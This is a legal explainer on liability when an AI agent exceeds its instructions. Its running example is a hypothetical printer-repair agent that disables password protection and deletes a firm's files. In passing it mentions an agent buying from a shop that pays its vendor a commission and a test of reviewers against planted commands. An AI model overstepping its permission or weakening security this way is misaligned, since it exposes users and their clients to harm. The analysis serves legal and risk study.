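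## Whose act it is in law

The IT provider can secure the scan folder in one phone call, but the firm's clients may still want to know who is responsible for the three weeks it was open. The AI agent turned off the password check, but nobody can sue it because it owns nothing and can't appear in court. A court therefore has to treat what the agent did as the act of a person or a company.

Lawyers have two main ways of deciding whose act it is when an AI agent changes a setting. They can treat the agent as a tool, so that its acts count as the user's and its faults as the maker's. Or they can apply the law on human agents, such as brokers and employees, and ask whether the user had authorised the act.

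Air Canada tried to blame its chatbot for wrongly telling a customer that he could claim a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains, held the company responsible for the information on its website, whether a page or a chatbot supplied it.

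### What an instruction authorises

Under US law, agency arises when two people agree that one (the agent) will act on behalf of the other (the principal) and under the principal's control. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) explain how the agent's authority limits what the agent may do.

Actual authority covers what the principal told the agent to do and what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want. In Desai and Riedl's example, a boss hands an assistant a document at 3 p.m. that must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier, although others charge $100 and $75. The assistant probably has authority to do this, because the job is urgent and the boss didn't mention cost.

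Apparent authority protects outsiders who reasonably believe, because of something the principal did, that the agent may act for the principal. If the bookkeeping firm lets an agent answer email from the firm's address, a client may be able to rely on a price the agent quotes, even if the owner had told the agent never to quote prices. Apparent authority matters little when an agent changes a Windows setting, because no outsider is making a deal.

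These rules fit software badly because a program can't agree to act for anyone, has no beliefs for a court to test and can't be deterred by a lawsuit. A workable substitute, by analogy, is to ask what a competent human technician would have understood from the same instruction, but courts have not yet settled on a test.

Frankfurt Kurnit expects a typed command, a setting or a permission toggle to serve as evidence of express authority. But a toggle often grants access without making clear what the access is for. An owner who chooses "Allow always" for the six Windows folders lets the agent write to Downloads, but doesn't thereby authorise every change it could make there. "Never allow" is much clearer, because an express ban overrides anything an agent might infer from the task.

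The firm also suggests that authority might be implied if a user has repeatedly let an agent do a certain kind of task without stepping in. This rule would be harsh on anyone with approval fatigue.

### The five printer changes

The owner's only instruction was to make the printer work from the laptop again. Judged by what a competent technician would take from it, the five changes come out like this:

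| Change | Did the request authorise it? | What could alter the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A. Re-add the printer | Yes, any technician would try this | A rule to ask first |
| B. Set the office Wi-Fi to private | Probably, for that network only | An instruction to leave the network alone |
| C. Turn on file and printer sharing | Probably, because scans arrive in a shared folder | Other shared folders on the laptop that the owner has forgotten |
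| D. Turn off password-protected sharing | No, because the printer can log in with a password | A click on "Allow" |
| E. Delete 40 GB of downloads | No, because printing doesn't need the space | A request to free up disk space |

A principal can also ratify an act, which means authorising it afterwards, by knowingly accepting its benefits. The owner had three weeks of working scans because of D, but didn't ratify it because they didn't know about it. If the IT provider explains the risk and the owner leaves the protection off for convenience, the owner has probably ratified the change.

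If a human technician had done D, a finding that it was unauthorised would let the owner claim against the technician. An agent has no money, so the owner has to claim against the vendor instead, on other legal grounds. The finding also doesn't free the firm from responsibility to its clients, because they entrusted their papers to the firm and the firm put an agent on the laptop that held them. Whether D was authorised therefore matters mostly between the owner and the vendor.

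### Agency law as a guide to design

Desai, a law professor, and Riedl, a computer scientist, don't want courts to apply agency law directly to software. They fear that treating programs as legal agents could lead to treating them as legal persons, and that companies could then use this to avoid liability, as Air Canada tried to do. They propose instead using agency law as a list of problems for designers to solve.

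A good human agent checks with the principal when the limits of a job are unclear. Desai and Riedl want software to do the same by explaining how it interprets the task before it does anything irreversible, so that the user can correct it. For the printer, the agent could state that it interprets "work" as including scanning and the request as setting no limit on who may open the scans. Desai and Riedl also want vendors to keep logs in case of litigation.

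Desai and Riedl's most original proposal concerns loyalty. A user asks an agent to buy a record player for under $450, and it buys one for $350 although another shop sells the same model for $300. The more expensive shop pays the agent's vendor a commission. The agent has followed every instruction, but the user has paid $50 more than necessary. A repair agent could do something similar by moving a firm's scans to its vendor's paid cloud storage when the existing folder needed only a password. Desai and Riedl note that a 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranked the deploying company's instructions above the user's. They argue that, in legal terms, such an agent could be working for the company.

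Other scholars want more outside control. In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt also finds the traditional remedies of agency law ill-suited to software, but he looks to broader principles of inclusivity, visibility and liability. Jonathan Zittrain has called for agents to carry something like a licence plate. Desai and Riedl reply that these proposals overlook restraints that already exist online. For instance, an agent's order goes through only if the shop accepts it, and a payment service checks who is paying.

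Desai and Riedl's reply works for shopping but is much weaker for an office laptop, where an agent can turn off a password check without any other company's cooperation. They note that OpenClaw can run any command a person could, which gets around some of the barriers they describe. Their design advice is sound for computer repair, but their confidence in outside restraints isn't justified there.

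### When the agent buys or agrees to something

In the US, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, lets programs form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act similarly prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent took part, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

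While re-adding the printer, the agent might accept the manufacturer's licence terms or sign the firm up for monthly ink deliveries. The firm couldn't escape the ink contract just by showing that no human had clicked to accept it. It could still argue that the agent had no authority to subscribe, but the manufacturer would reply that the order came from the firm's own account with a valid card.

Desai and Riedl recount a case in which OpenAI's Operator bought a *Washington Post* reporter a dozen eggs for $31.43, including tax and delivery. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before any significant action, but the reporter said it hadn't asked, which the shop could hardly have known.

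The uniform act may also let an individual cancel a transaction if they made an error while dealing with someone else's automated system and the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning what they received, and not have benefited from it. This could help a person who types 10 toner cartridges instead of 1. The rule doesn't clearly cover a mistake by the buyer's own agent, and an incorporated business may not count as an individual.

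Both acts concern dealings between two or more parties. They don't help with B, C, D or E, because nobody makes a contract by changing a setting or deleting a file on their own laptop.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, issued the most prominent US ruling on agents so far. It concerned Comet, Perplexity's web browser, which has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next.

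Amazon told Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon's shop, then sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, reasoning that the company entered customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's.

The appeals court cancelled that order. Writing for the three-judge panel in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) said that the federal law punishes a person who gains access to a computer, and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. On the evidence so far, the user was the one who accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

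The panel was also cautious because the act is mainly a criminal statute, so courts resolve real ambiguities in it against liability. If Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, customers who asked it to shop for them might have been accomplices to a crime, and the panel thought it unlikely that Congress intended this.

In this ruling, the panel was deciding whether Amazon was likely to win on the meaning of "access". Smith expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims (claims for harm outside a contract). A vendor might quote the ruling to argue that whatever an agent does is the user's act, but it doesn't go that far. Even when the user is the one acting, the vendor may still be liable, just as a carmaker can be liable for faulty brakes when someone else is driving.

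Amazon's complaint in the case concerned its servers, accounts and customers' shopping experience, not damage to a user's own machine. If an agent deletes a bookkeeper's files, everyone may agree that the bookkeeper was entitled to use the laptop. The dispute is then about whether somebody was careless or supplied a defective product.

McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but stresses that it is narrow. In comments on the same post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks what the decision means for users. Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, so a customer who uses an agent on a shopping site that forbids agents may be breaking a contract.

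FindLaw (2026) reports that on 18 August Amazon asked the full court for a rehearing. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest bid and left the August ruling in place.

### California rules out one excuse

California has dealt with the Air Canada argument by statute. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, covers lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

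Because of the word "used", the law covers the bookkeeping firm as well as the vendor. If clients sue the firm in California, the firm can't defend itself by arguing that the agent turned off the password check on its own. If the firm sues the vendor, the vendor can't use that argument either.

Defendants keep their other defenses, such as disputing what caused the harm, arguing that nobody could have foreseen it, or pointing to someone else's share of the fault. California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, gives the example of a navigation company that skips safety tests before a car using its software injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian still has to show that the company was careless, but the company can't avoid liability by blaming the software for accelerating.

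TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that the bill would in effect impose strict liability and remove arguments about foreseeability and user error. The final text removes most of the basis for that objection, because it still allows evidence on foreseeability and on other people's fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The ban may not change many outcomes, since no court had yet tested the defence it abolishes, according to the Legislature's analysis.

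The statute makes the user's click more important, because a vendor that can't blame the model has good reason to blame the person who approved the change. California reduces a claimant's compensation by the claimant's own share of the fault. If the firm has a valid $20,000 negligence claim against the vendor and the jury assigns 40% of the fault to the owner for clicking "Allow", the firm would receive $12,000.

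### What users agree to in the vendors' terms

Vendors also try to assign responsibility by contract. Anthropic's consumer terms define "Actions" to include manipulating software and interacting with systems on the user's behalf, and make the user responsible for "all Actions". The user also promises to have every permission needed for them. For a bookkeeper, that could include permission to let an agent handle clients' papers.

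The Loyal Agents project compared consumer terms from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. It found that all four implicitly left risk with the user, through disclaimers and similar clauses, and that paying for a subscription made no material difference. The table compares US consumer terms from three of those vendors and Microsoft. Each cap is the most the vendor agrees to pay where the law allows a limit.

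| Vendor and version | What the terms put on the user | Cap on the vendor's liability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Responsibility for all inputs and actions | $100 or the past 12 months' fees, whichever is greater |
| OpenAI, January 2026 | The risk of relying on output | $100 or the past 12 months' fees, whichever is greater |
| Google, May 2024 | A service supplied "as is", with warnings about professional advice | $200 or the past 12 months' fees, whichever is greater |
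| Microsoft, September 2025 | Answering other people's claims about the user's use of its AI services | One month's fee, or $10 if the service is free |

The Anthropic figure comes from *Limitation of Liability Cap* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a newer version of Anthropic's terms in October, so anyone planning a claim should check the clause again.

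These caps are far smaller than the losses agents can cause. A user who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 under the first three sets of terms and $20 under Microsoft's. The developer whose server Codex damaged estimated the cost at more than $10,000.

A small firm may not know which terms apply to it. Under an older version of Anthropic's consumer terms, the commercial terms did not cover Claude.ai or Claude Pro, even when an organisation used them. That version defined a consumer as someone acting wholly or mainly outside their trade, so a bookkeeper who bought Claude Pro for the office could have been bound by the consumer terms without counting as a consumer.

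Loyal Agents notes that OpenAI's Business Services Agreement expressly rules out an agency relationship. The clause matters because the company behind a program can be a legal agent, even though the program itself can't, and a vendor acting as its customer's agent would owe the customer loyalty and care. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed job applicants to pursue a claim that Workday, whose software had screened them, was acting as the employers' agent. A court may disregard such a clause and consider how the two companies actually dealt with each other, but the clause makes it harder for the customer to argue that the vendor was its agent.

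Frankfurt Kurnit advises businesses to negotiate for a promise that the vendor will cover harm from unauthorised actions. A five-person firm will rarely get one and usually has to accept the standard terms or go without the product. But the terms bind only the people who agreed to them, and the firm's clients never accepted a $240 cap. Even for the firm, consumer and product law may override parts of the terms.

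### Whether "Allow" moves the blame

If the owner did see a prompt for D and clicked "Allow", the vendor has a respectable argument that the owner should bear the result. Courts generally hold people to what they agree to, including documents they sign without reading. The owner also knows things the vendor can't, such as whose papers are in the folder and who visits the office. If approval never counted, owners would have little reason to read prompts, and vendors might refuse any task that carries a risk.

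The case against that argument draws on work by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who studied how people assign blame after accidents involving automated systems. People often blame the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over what happened. Elish calls that operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, but this protects the technology and its makers instead of the human.

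The bookkeeper fits this description well. The agent chose D, and the vendor designed the prompt and decided what it would explain. The owner had a few seconds, a broken scanner and no training. The vendor can't easily claim that careless approval was unforeseeable, because a claimant could cite Anthropic's own test with planted commands as evidence that it was foreseeable. That would be awkward for Anthropic and might discourage other companies from publishing such evidence.

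Still, a user isn't always helpless. The owner chose to use an agent and benefits from the repair. People also refuse some requests, as Yan's participants did. If those refusals count as real decisions, it would be odd to treat their approvals as worthless.

The fairest approach is to weigh a click by what the prompt disclosed. If the owner approved D in its technical wording, which never mentions a password, the click shows only that the owner wanted the job finished. If the prompt explained the risk to clients and the safer alternative, the owner took a known risk. Similarly, in medical law, a signed consent form doesn't necessarily protect a doctor who failed to explain a serious risk. No US court appears to have applied this reasoning to an agent's approval prompt, and a vendor's terms may conflict with it.

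The owner's claim also depends on who clicked. If the owner forwarded the prompt to the IT provider and the provider approved D, the owner has a much better claim, because an IT provider can be an agent in the full legal sense, and agency law requires people with special skills to use the care that goes with those skills. If an employee with no authority over the firm's security settings clicked, the vendor may still be able to rely on that click if the firm gave the employee an administrator account.

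The owner's approval may shift part of the loss from the vendor to the firm, but it can't waive the rights of clients, who never saw the prompt.

### When the vendor's own review approved the change

Under automated review, the vendor's model may let D run without a prompt. The vendor can then point only to the owner's earlier choice of automated review, not to the owner's consent to D itself. Even that choice is weak evidence of consent where automated review is the default, as it now is for many Claude users.

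Goldman's comments on *Amazon v. Perplexity* suggest why this could matter. In an earlier case about Cablevision's remote video recorders, a court held that the customers made the recordings because they pressed the button. With automated review, nobody presses a button for each change. Goldman also reads the Amazon ruling as inviting courts to examine exactly what a vendor does, and to shift liability once the vendor crosses a line that nobody has yet defined. A vendor that approves each action comes much closer to control than one that supplies a program and leaves the decisions to the user.

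Most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from reading too much permission into the conversation. This mistake closely fits agency law, under which a human assistant who made it would have misjudged the limits of their authority. In California, the vendor couldn't defend itself by arguing that the reviewing model had made the decision autonomously.

The vendor would still have a reasonable defence. Negligence depends on whether a company took reasonable care, and Anthropic can show that its reviewer caught far more of the planted commands than people did. A company that replaces a weak safeguard with a better one isn't careless merely because the better one sometimes fails. The owner would answer that the test involved programmers' work, not an office laptop. The vendor would also rely on its terms. Anthropic's make the user responsible for all actions, and that clause makes no exception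 for actions Anthropic's own reviewer approved.

An owner who turns off both prompts and review has a weaker case, because the vendor can argue that the owner knowingly gave up those protections. But OpenAI's admission that the July deletions shouldn't have happened even with full access would help a user argue that the fault lay in the product.

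## Claiming for damage: households and small businesses

Suppose the agent made both harmful printer changes. Change E deleted 40 GB of downloads, which turned out to include family photos and clients' papers. Change D left the scan folder open to anyone on the network. Under the vendor's terms, the owner can recover at most a year's fees or a couple of hundred dollars, so to recover more, the owner needs a law that overrides those terms.

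In the EU, such a law starts to apply on 9 December 2026. It could greatly help a household that has lost its photos, but it does very little for a firm that has lost its accounts and almost nothing for people whose papers strangers could open.

### Liability without proof of carelessness

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* on liability for defective products (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable, meaning they must pay for damage caused by a defective product even if they were not careless. Software counts as a product. The directive's recitals, explanatory paragraphs that guide courts but don't bind them on their own, say it doesn't matter whether the software runs on a laptop or in the cloud. They give AI systems as an example of software. Free software is covered too if a business supplies it commercially.

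The manufacturer will usually be the vendor. The developer of the underlying model may also be liable as the maker of a component, in which case the claimant can demand the full amount from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can seek compensation from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. A company that puts its own brand on somebody else's agent also counts as the manufacturer, so an IT provider that resells an agent under its own name takes on this liability.

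The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This probably protects the foundation behind OpenClaw, but not a company that builds OpenClaw into a product it sells.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A vendor can't make an unsafe agent safe just by listing everything that might go wrong. The vendor must also allow for foreseeable misuse, such as the recitals' example of a machine operator whose concentration lapses. Approval fatigue is similar, so a careless click on "Allow" probably counts too. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. By these standards, an agent that deletes photos while repairing a printer looks defective, although no court has yet decided such a case.

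The owner's click could still affect the claim, because a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. A third party's act doesn't reduce compensation, so the vendor would still owe the full amount if a defective agent deleted the photos because a criminal had hidden instructions in a web page.

Article 15 prevents vendors from limiting this liability by contract, so neither a $100 cap nor a clause making the user responsible for all of the agent's actions would defeat the claim.

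### What the claimant has to prove

The owner must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A bookkeeper can't examine a language model to find out what went wrong, so the directive makes the proof easier in several ways:

- Disclosure: once the owner has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can require the vendor to present it in an understandable form. If the vendor doesn't comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective.
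- Broken safety rules: the court presumes a defect if the agent breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- Obvious malfunction: the court presumes a defect if the product plainly malfunctioned in ordinary use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. A printer repair that empties a photo folder may be nearly as obvious, unless the owner approved the deletion.
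- Typical damage: if the agent was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- Technical complexity: if proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the owner need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. The owner doesn't have to explain how the AI works.

The vendor can challenge each of these presumptions and ask the court to protect its trade secrets. It can also ask for evidence from the owner, who should therefore keep the laptop's records, even if they show that the owner clicked "Allow".

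Disclosure is of little use if nobody kept a log of what the agent changed. A detailed log may help the customer win, which gives vendors a reason to record less. But a vendor without a log will also find it harder to disprove a presumption against it.

The recitals partly correct this. If the law requires a product to be able to log its operation and the product can't, the court should presume a defect. No general rule yet requires desktop agents to have this ability, so the presumption may not help their users until the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act apply in December 2027.

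The owner has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation for lost files normally ends ten years after the product went on the market.

### Photos, accounts and files that are both

Article 6 covers the destruction or corruption of data "not used for professional purposes". Commentators summarise this differently. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) describes the German law as covering privately used data, which could include a file used both at home and at work. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) refers to "non-professional data", which suggests such a file is excluded.

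The narrower reading is almost certainly right. The European Commission's original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022), excluded only data used "exclusively" for professional purposes. The final text dropped that word for data but kept it for physical property. Recital 22 confirms that a file used even partly for work is excluded, to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. The German government's bill, in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), interprets the article the same way.

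For the owner's laptop, this leads to some odd results:

| What the agent damages | How the owner uses it | Does Article 6 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Family photos | At home | Yes |
| Clients' accounts | At work | No |
| A family photo that also appears on the firm's website | Both | No |
| A spreadsheet of household and business spending | Both | No |
| The owner's own laptop | Both | Yes, if the damage is physical |

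If an agent wore out the laptop's solid-state drive, as Codex's diagnostic logging might have done, the owner could therefore claim for the drive but not for the accounts stored on it. According to the German bill, it doesn't matter whether the owner was using the laptop for work or privately when the damage happened.

A vendor might argue that the exclusion also covers the photos. EU law defines data to include compilations, and a Downloads folder containing both photos and clients' papers could be treated as one compilation used partly for work. That reading would leave many self-employed people with no protection for their private files, and a court is more likely to consider each file separately. The owner can avoid the argument by keeping family photos in a separate folder.

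Only natural persons can claim under the directive. If the bookkeeping firm is a company, it cannot claim, but its owner can still claim personally for the photos. A sole trader is a natural person but gains little from this, because the accounts are professional data.

According to the recitals, the vendor should pay the cost of recovering files. Under the German bill, the owner can demand the money instead of letting the manufacturer attempt the repair. If a recovery service charges €1,200 for the 40 GB, and family photos make up 10 GB of it, a court that divided the cost by volume would award the owner €300. But if the service would have charged the same amount to recover the photos alone, the owner could reasonably claim all €1,200. The directive leaves such calculations to national law.

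The owner may have no financial loss to claim for if they can restore the photos from a backup at no cost. If nobody can restore the photos, there may also be no recovery bill to claim for, and national law then determines whether the owner gets anything for the photos' sentimental value.

The directive doesn't treat the exposed scan folder as lost data, since the files are still there. The recitals distinguish data leaks from destroyed data and state that a privacy infringement does not by itself create liability under the directive. They also exclude pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that doesn't follow from an injury or from damage to property or data, such as the cost of an unwanted ink subscription. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand doesn't have to compensate customers under the directive for money the agent loses.

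### Which agents the new rules cover

The new rules apply to products placed on the market, or first used commercially, after 8 December 2026. The directive originally said "after 9 December", while the old rules covered only products from before 9 December. Read literally, neither set of rules covered a product launched on 9 December. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date to 8 December, and the correction appeared in the EU's Official Journal in May 2026.

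In the printer example, the agent did its work on 24 November 2026, so the 1985 directive still applies. Under that directive, the owner can't claim for lost data, must bear the first €500 of any property damage, and may have to argue that downloaded software is a product.

The date is harder to apply to agents that people use after 8 December. A product is placed on the market when somebody first supplies it in the EU. Under the EU's guidance, each unit of a physical product counts separately, so a printer made and sold in 2027 comes under the new rules even if the model is old. A cloud subscription has no obvious unit, so courts will have to decide whether a customer who signs up in January 2027 gets a new product or one that has been on the market since 2025.

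Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that "any substantial modification or update" made after the new rules start to apply may bring an older product under them. Under the directive's recitals, an update has this effect only if it is a substantial modification. Product-safety law may define what is substantial. If it doesn't, the update must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk.

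An update that lets a chat assistant delete local files would probably meet both conditions, unless the vendor had planned for it from the start. An update that only corrects a spelling mistake would not. It is much less clear whether the conditions are met when a vendor replaces the model without changing the interface, because the agent's purpose is the same but the new model may be more likely to delete the wrong folder. The owner should therefore record the agent's version and model, as well as what it did.

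Once the new rules cover an agent, its vendor usually escapes liability if the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. The vendor loses this defence if the defect comes from software under its control, including an update it supplied.

Each member state also has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December, and not all of them will be ready:

- Germany's parliament passed its law in October, and it takes effect on 9 December, as Nicolas reports.
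- Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted their laws by August, according to Covington (2025) in an updated post.
- Austria published a draft on 23 October, but Wolf Theiss found that no government bill had reached parliament.
- Bulgaria's draft had not reached parliament by 27 November. It would apply retroactively if adopted late.
- France and Ireland were among seven states that Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* listed as being at an early stage.

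A household generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a country misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the household may have a claim against the state for the delay.

### Consumer law in the EU and the UK

Another EU law, the Digital Content Directive of 2019, applies to consumer contracts for digital content and services. An agent supplied under such a contract has to match its description and do what users can reasonably expect. If it doesn't, the consumer can have it fixed, pay less or end the contract. If the agent is supplied continuously, the trader usually has to prove that it worked properly during the period when the problem appeared.

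These remedies mainly concern the agent itself, so a consumer who has lost ten years of photos might be refunded only a few months' subscription fees. National law determines whether the consumer can also claim damages.

The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 deals with the damage more directly. Under section 46, a trader must repair the damage or pay compensation if digital content it supplied damages a consumer's device or other digital content, and reasonable care and skill would have prevented that kind of damage. This applies even if the content was free. Any term limiting this liability has to pass a fairness test.

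Somebody whose agent deletes their photos faces two uncertainties. The Act defines digital content as data "produced and supplied in digital form", and the photos may not count because nobody supplied them to their owner. A court might also treat a cloud agent as a service rather than digital content. The trader would then have to provide the service with reasonable care and skill, so the argument over carelessness would be much the same.

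A consumer under the UK Act is someone acting wholly or mainly outside their trade. Protection under the Act depends on why the person obtained the agent, while protection under the EU's product directive depends on how they used each file. If the owner bought the agent for the office, the Act might not cover family photos, but the directive could. If the owner bought it mainly for home use, the Act might cover a file used partly for work, which the directive excludes.

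The UK has not adopted the new EU rules. Its product liability law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, follows the 1985 directive and doesn't clearly cover standalone software. In 2025 the Law Commission of England and Wales took on a review of the Act, including how well it suits digital products and AI. Any change to the law would require legislation.

### Lost files in American courts

The United States has no equivalent federal law on lost data, so the owner would rely mostly on state law. There are three usual routes:

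- Negligence: the owner must prove that the vendor failed to take reasonable care. Many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and courts disagree about whether deleted files count as damaged property.
- Warranty: a business that sells goods usually promises, without having to state it, that they are fit for ordinary use. Some courts apply this rule to software, but vendors commonly disclaim the promise by supplying their agents "as is". A few states, including Massachusetts, restrict such disclaimers in consumer sales.
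- Product liability: courts have traditionally been reluctant to treat software as a product. In 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed a product claim over a Character.AI chatbot to proceed, but that case concerned a teenager's death. A claim for lost photos alone is much weaker.

The firm's claim for lost accounts will usually depend on its contract with the vendor. The firm can argue that the contract's liability cap is unenforceable, for instance because the vendor was grossly negligent, but this is hard to prove.

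Suing may also cost more than the files are worth. A small claims court is cheaper, and in California an individual can claim up to $12,500 there without a lawyer, unless the vendor's terms require another procedure. European consumers can sometimes bring a claim together. Wolf Theiss notes that one such procedure in Austria needs at least 50 consumers with similar claims, a number that would be hard to reach if a faulty update harmed only a few people.

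### The dispute over new EU liability rules

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive, which it withdrew in 2025. On 22 October 2026, the European Parliament was divided over whether to replace it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and wanted the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people would expect the manufacturer to pay. She wants new rules that also cover how AI is developed and tested.

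Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, answered that Europe needs less regulation and already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, has also said that the AI Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous agents. But Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that Axel Voss, also of the centre-right, is among those who see gaps in the law.

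The main argument for new rules is that the product directive leaves out some losses. The AI Act lets regulators fine companies, but it doesn't give the bookkeeping firm a right to compensation. The withdrawn directive would have helped both businesses and individuals prove claims under national law, but it would not have imposed strict liability, so the firm would still have needed to show that somebody was at fault.

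The case for waiting before passing another law is that no court has yet issued a judgment under the product directive. Another law could add costs for small European software companies as well as large vendors before anyone knows how well the directive works. This argument is reasonable for households, which are about to gain new rights, but much less convincing for small firms, because the directive would not cover damage to their accounts even if it worked well.

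### What the firm owes its clients

The firm also has its own duty to protect clients' data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whoever or whatever changed the setting. A personal data breach includes accidental loss as well as disclosure, so D and E may each count as breaches if they affected clients' personal papers.

If the firm decides why and how it uses the data, it is a controller and must notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. It needn't notify if the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, but that would be hard to argue for exposed tax papers. If a visiting client opens the folder and shows the owner at 10 a.m. on Tuesday 15 December, the firm has until 10 a.m. on Friday, even though the exposure began in November. It can report what it knows by then and add the rest later.

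If the breach creates a high risk for clients, the firm must also tell them without undue delay. For some work, such as running payroll on a client's instructions, the firm may be a processor instead. It must then promptly tell that client about the breach, and the client decides whether to notify the authority.

Individual clients can claim compensation from the firm for financial loss or distress. They have to show actual damage, but the EU's Court of Justice has held that a well-founded fear of misuse can be enough. The firm has to prove that its security was appropriate. An action log can establish how long the folder was exposed. A record of which devices opened it could show that no stranger did, but Windows doesn't normally keep one, so the firm may be unable to reassure its clients.

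According to the German bill, claimants usually bring GDPR claims against the controller, whereas they bring product claims against the manufacturer. The clients can therefore claim against the firm for a loss that the firm can't recover from the vendor under the product directive. The firm would have to rely on its contract with the vendor or on general national law.

A household has fewer duties, because the GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal activities. A family whose own papers were accessible to guests doesn't have to notify anybody. It also has little chance of compensation unless national law makes the vendor responsible and the family can prove that somebody copied the papers and caused a loss.

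In California, a business must notify residents if an unauthorised person has acquired, or is reasonably believed to have acquired, certain unencrypted personal information. This information includes a name together with a Social Security or tax identification number. Since January 2026, the deadline has generally been 30 days after the business discovers the breach. If the information belongs to another business, the firm must tell the owner immediately.

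The word "acquired" may not cover a visitor who only looked at a few papers. If no record shows who opened or copied the files, the firm has to decide what it can reasonably believe happened, and it should take legal advice before deciding that no notice is due.

### Claims against an IT provider

The IT provider may be easier to sue than the vendor, because it is usually a local company with a contract written for the firm. But the firm has to show that the provider broke a promise or failed to use reasonable care. If the owner forwarded the approval prompt for D and the provider approved it without asking about the scan folder, the firm has a good case. If the owner installed the agent without telling anyone, the provider may have done nothing wrong.

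The firm's claim for the deleted downloads depends largely on who was responsible for backups. A contract for "backup monitoring" may require the provider only to check that the backup program ran. A promise of tested recovery gives the firm a much stronger claim, but the contract may still exclude lost data or cap the provider's liability. If the firm pays €150 a month and the cap is twelve months' fees, it can recover at most €1,800, even if the provider was clearly at fault.

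Under the new directive, an IT provider generally isn't liable as a manufacturer for an ordinary repair. It can be liable as one if it supplies the agent under its own brand, or if it substantially modifies an agent without the manufacturer's consent and then supplies it. If the provider handles personal data for the firm, the GDPR also requires a written agreement setting out the provider's duties.

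Before allowing an agent on the office laptop, the firm should ask the provider to put these points in the contract:

- who may approve changes to security settings
- which folders the provider backs up, and how often it tests recovery
- how quickly it will help after an exposure
- who keeps the logs, and for how long
- how much it will pay if it makes a mistake, and whether its insurance covers that amount

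### What insurance may leave out

A small firm may have several policies that appear to cover an agent's mistake. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and physical damage, and often excludes electronic data. Professional liability insurance may cover clients' claims about the firm's work. Cyber insurance is the most likely to pay for investigating a breach, notifying clients and restoring files.

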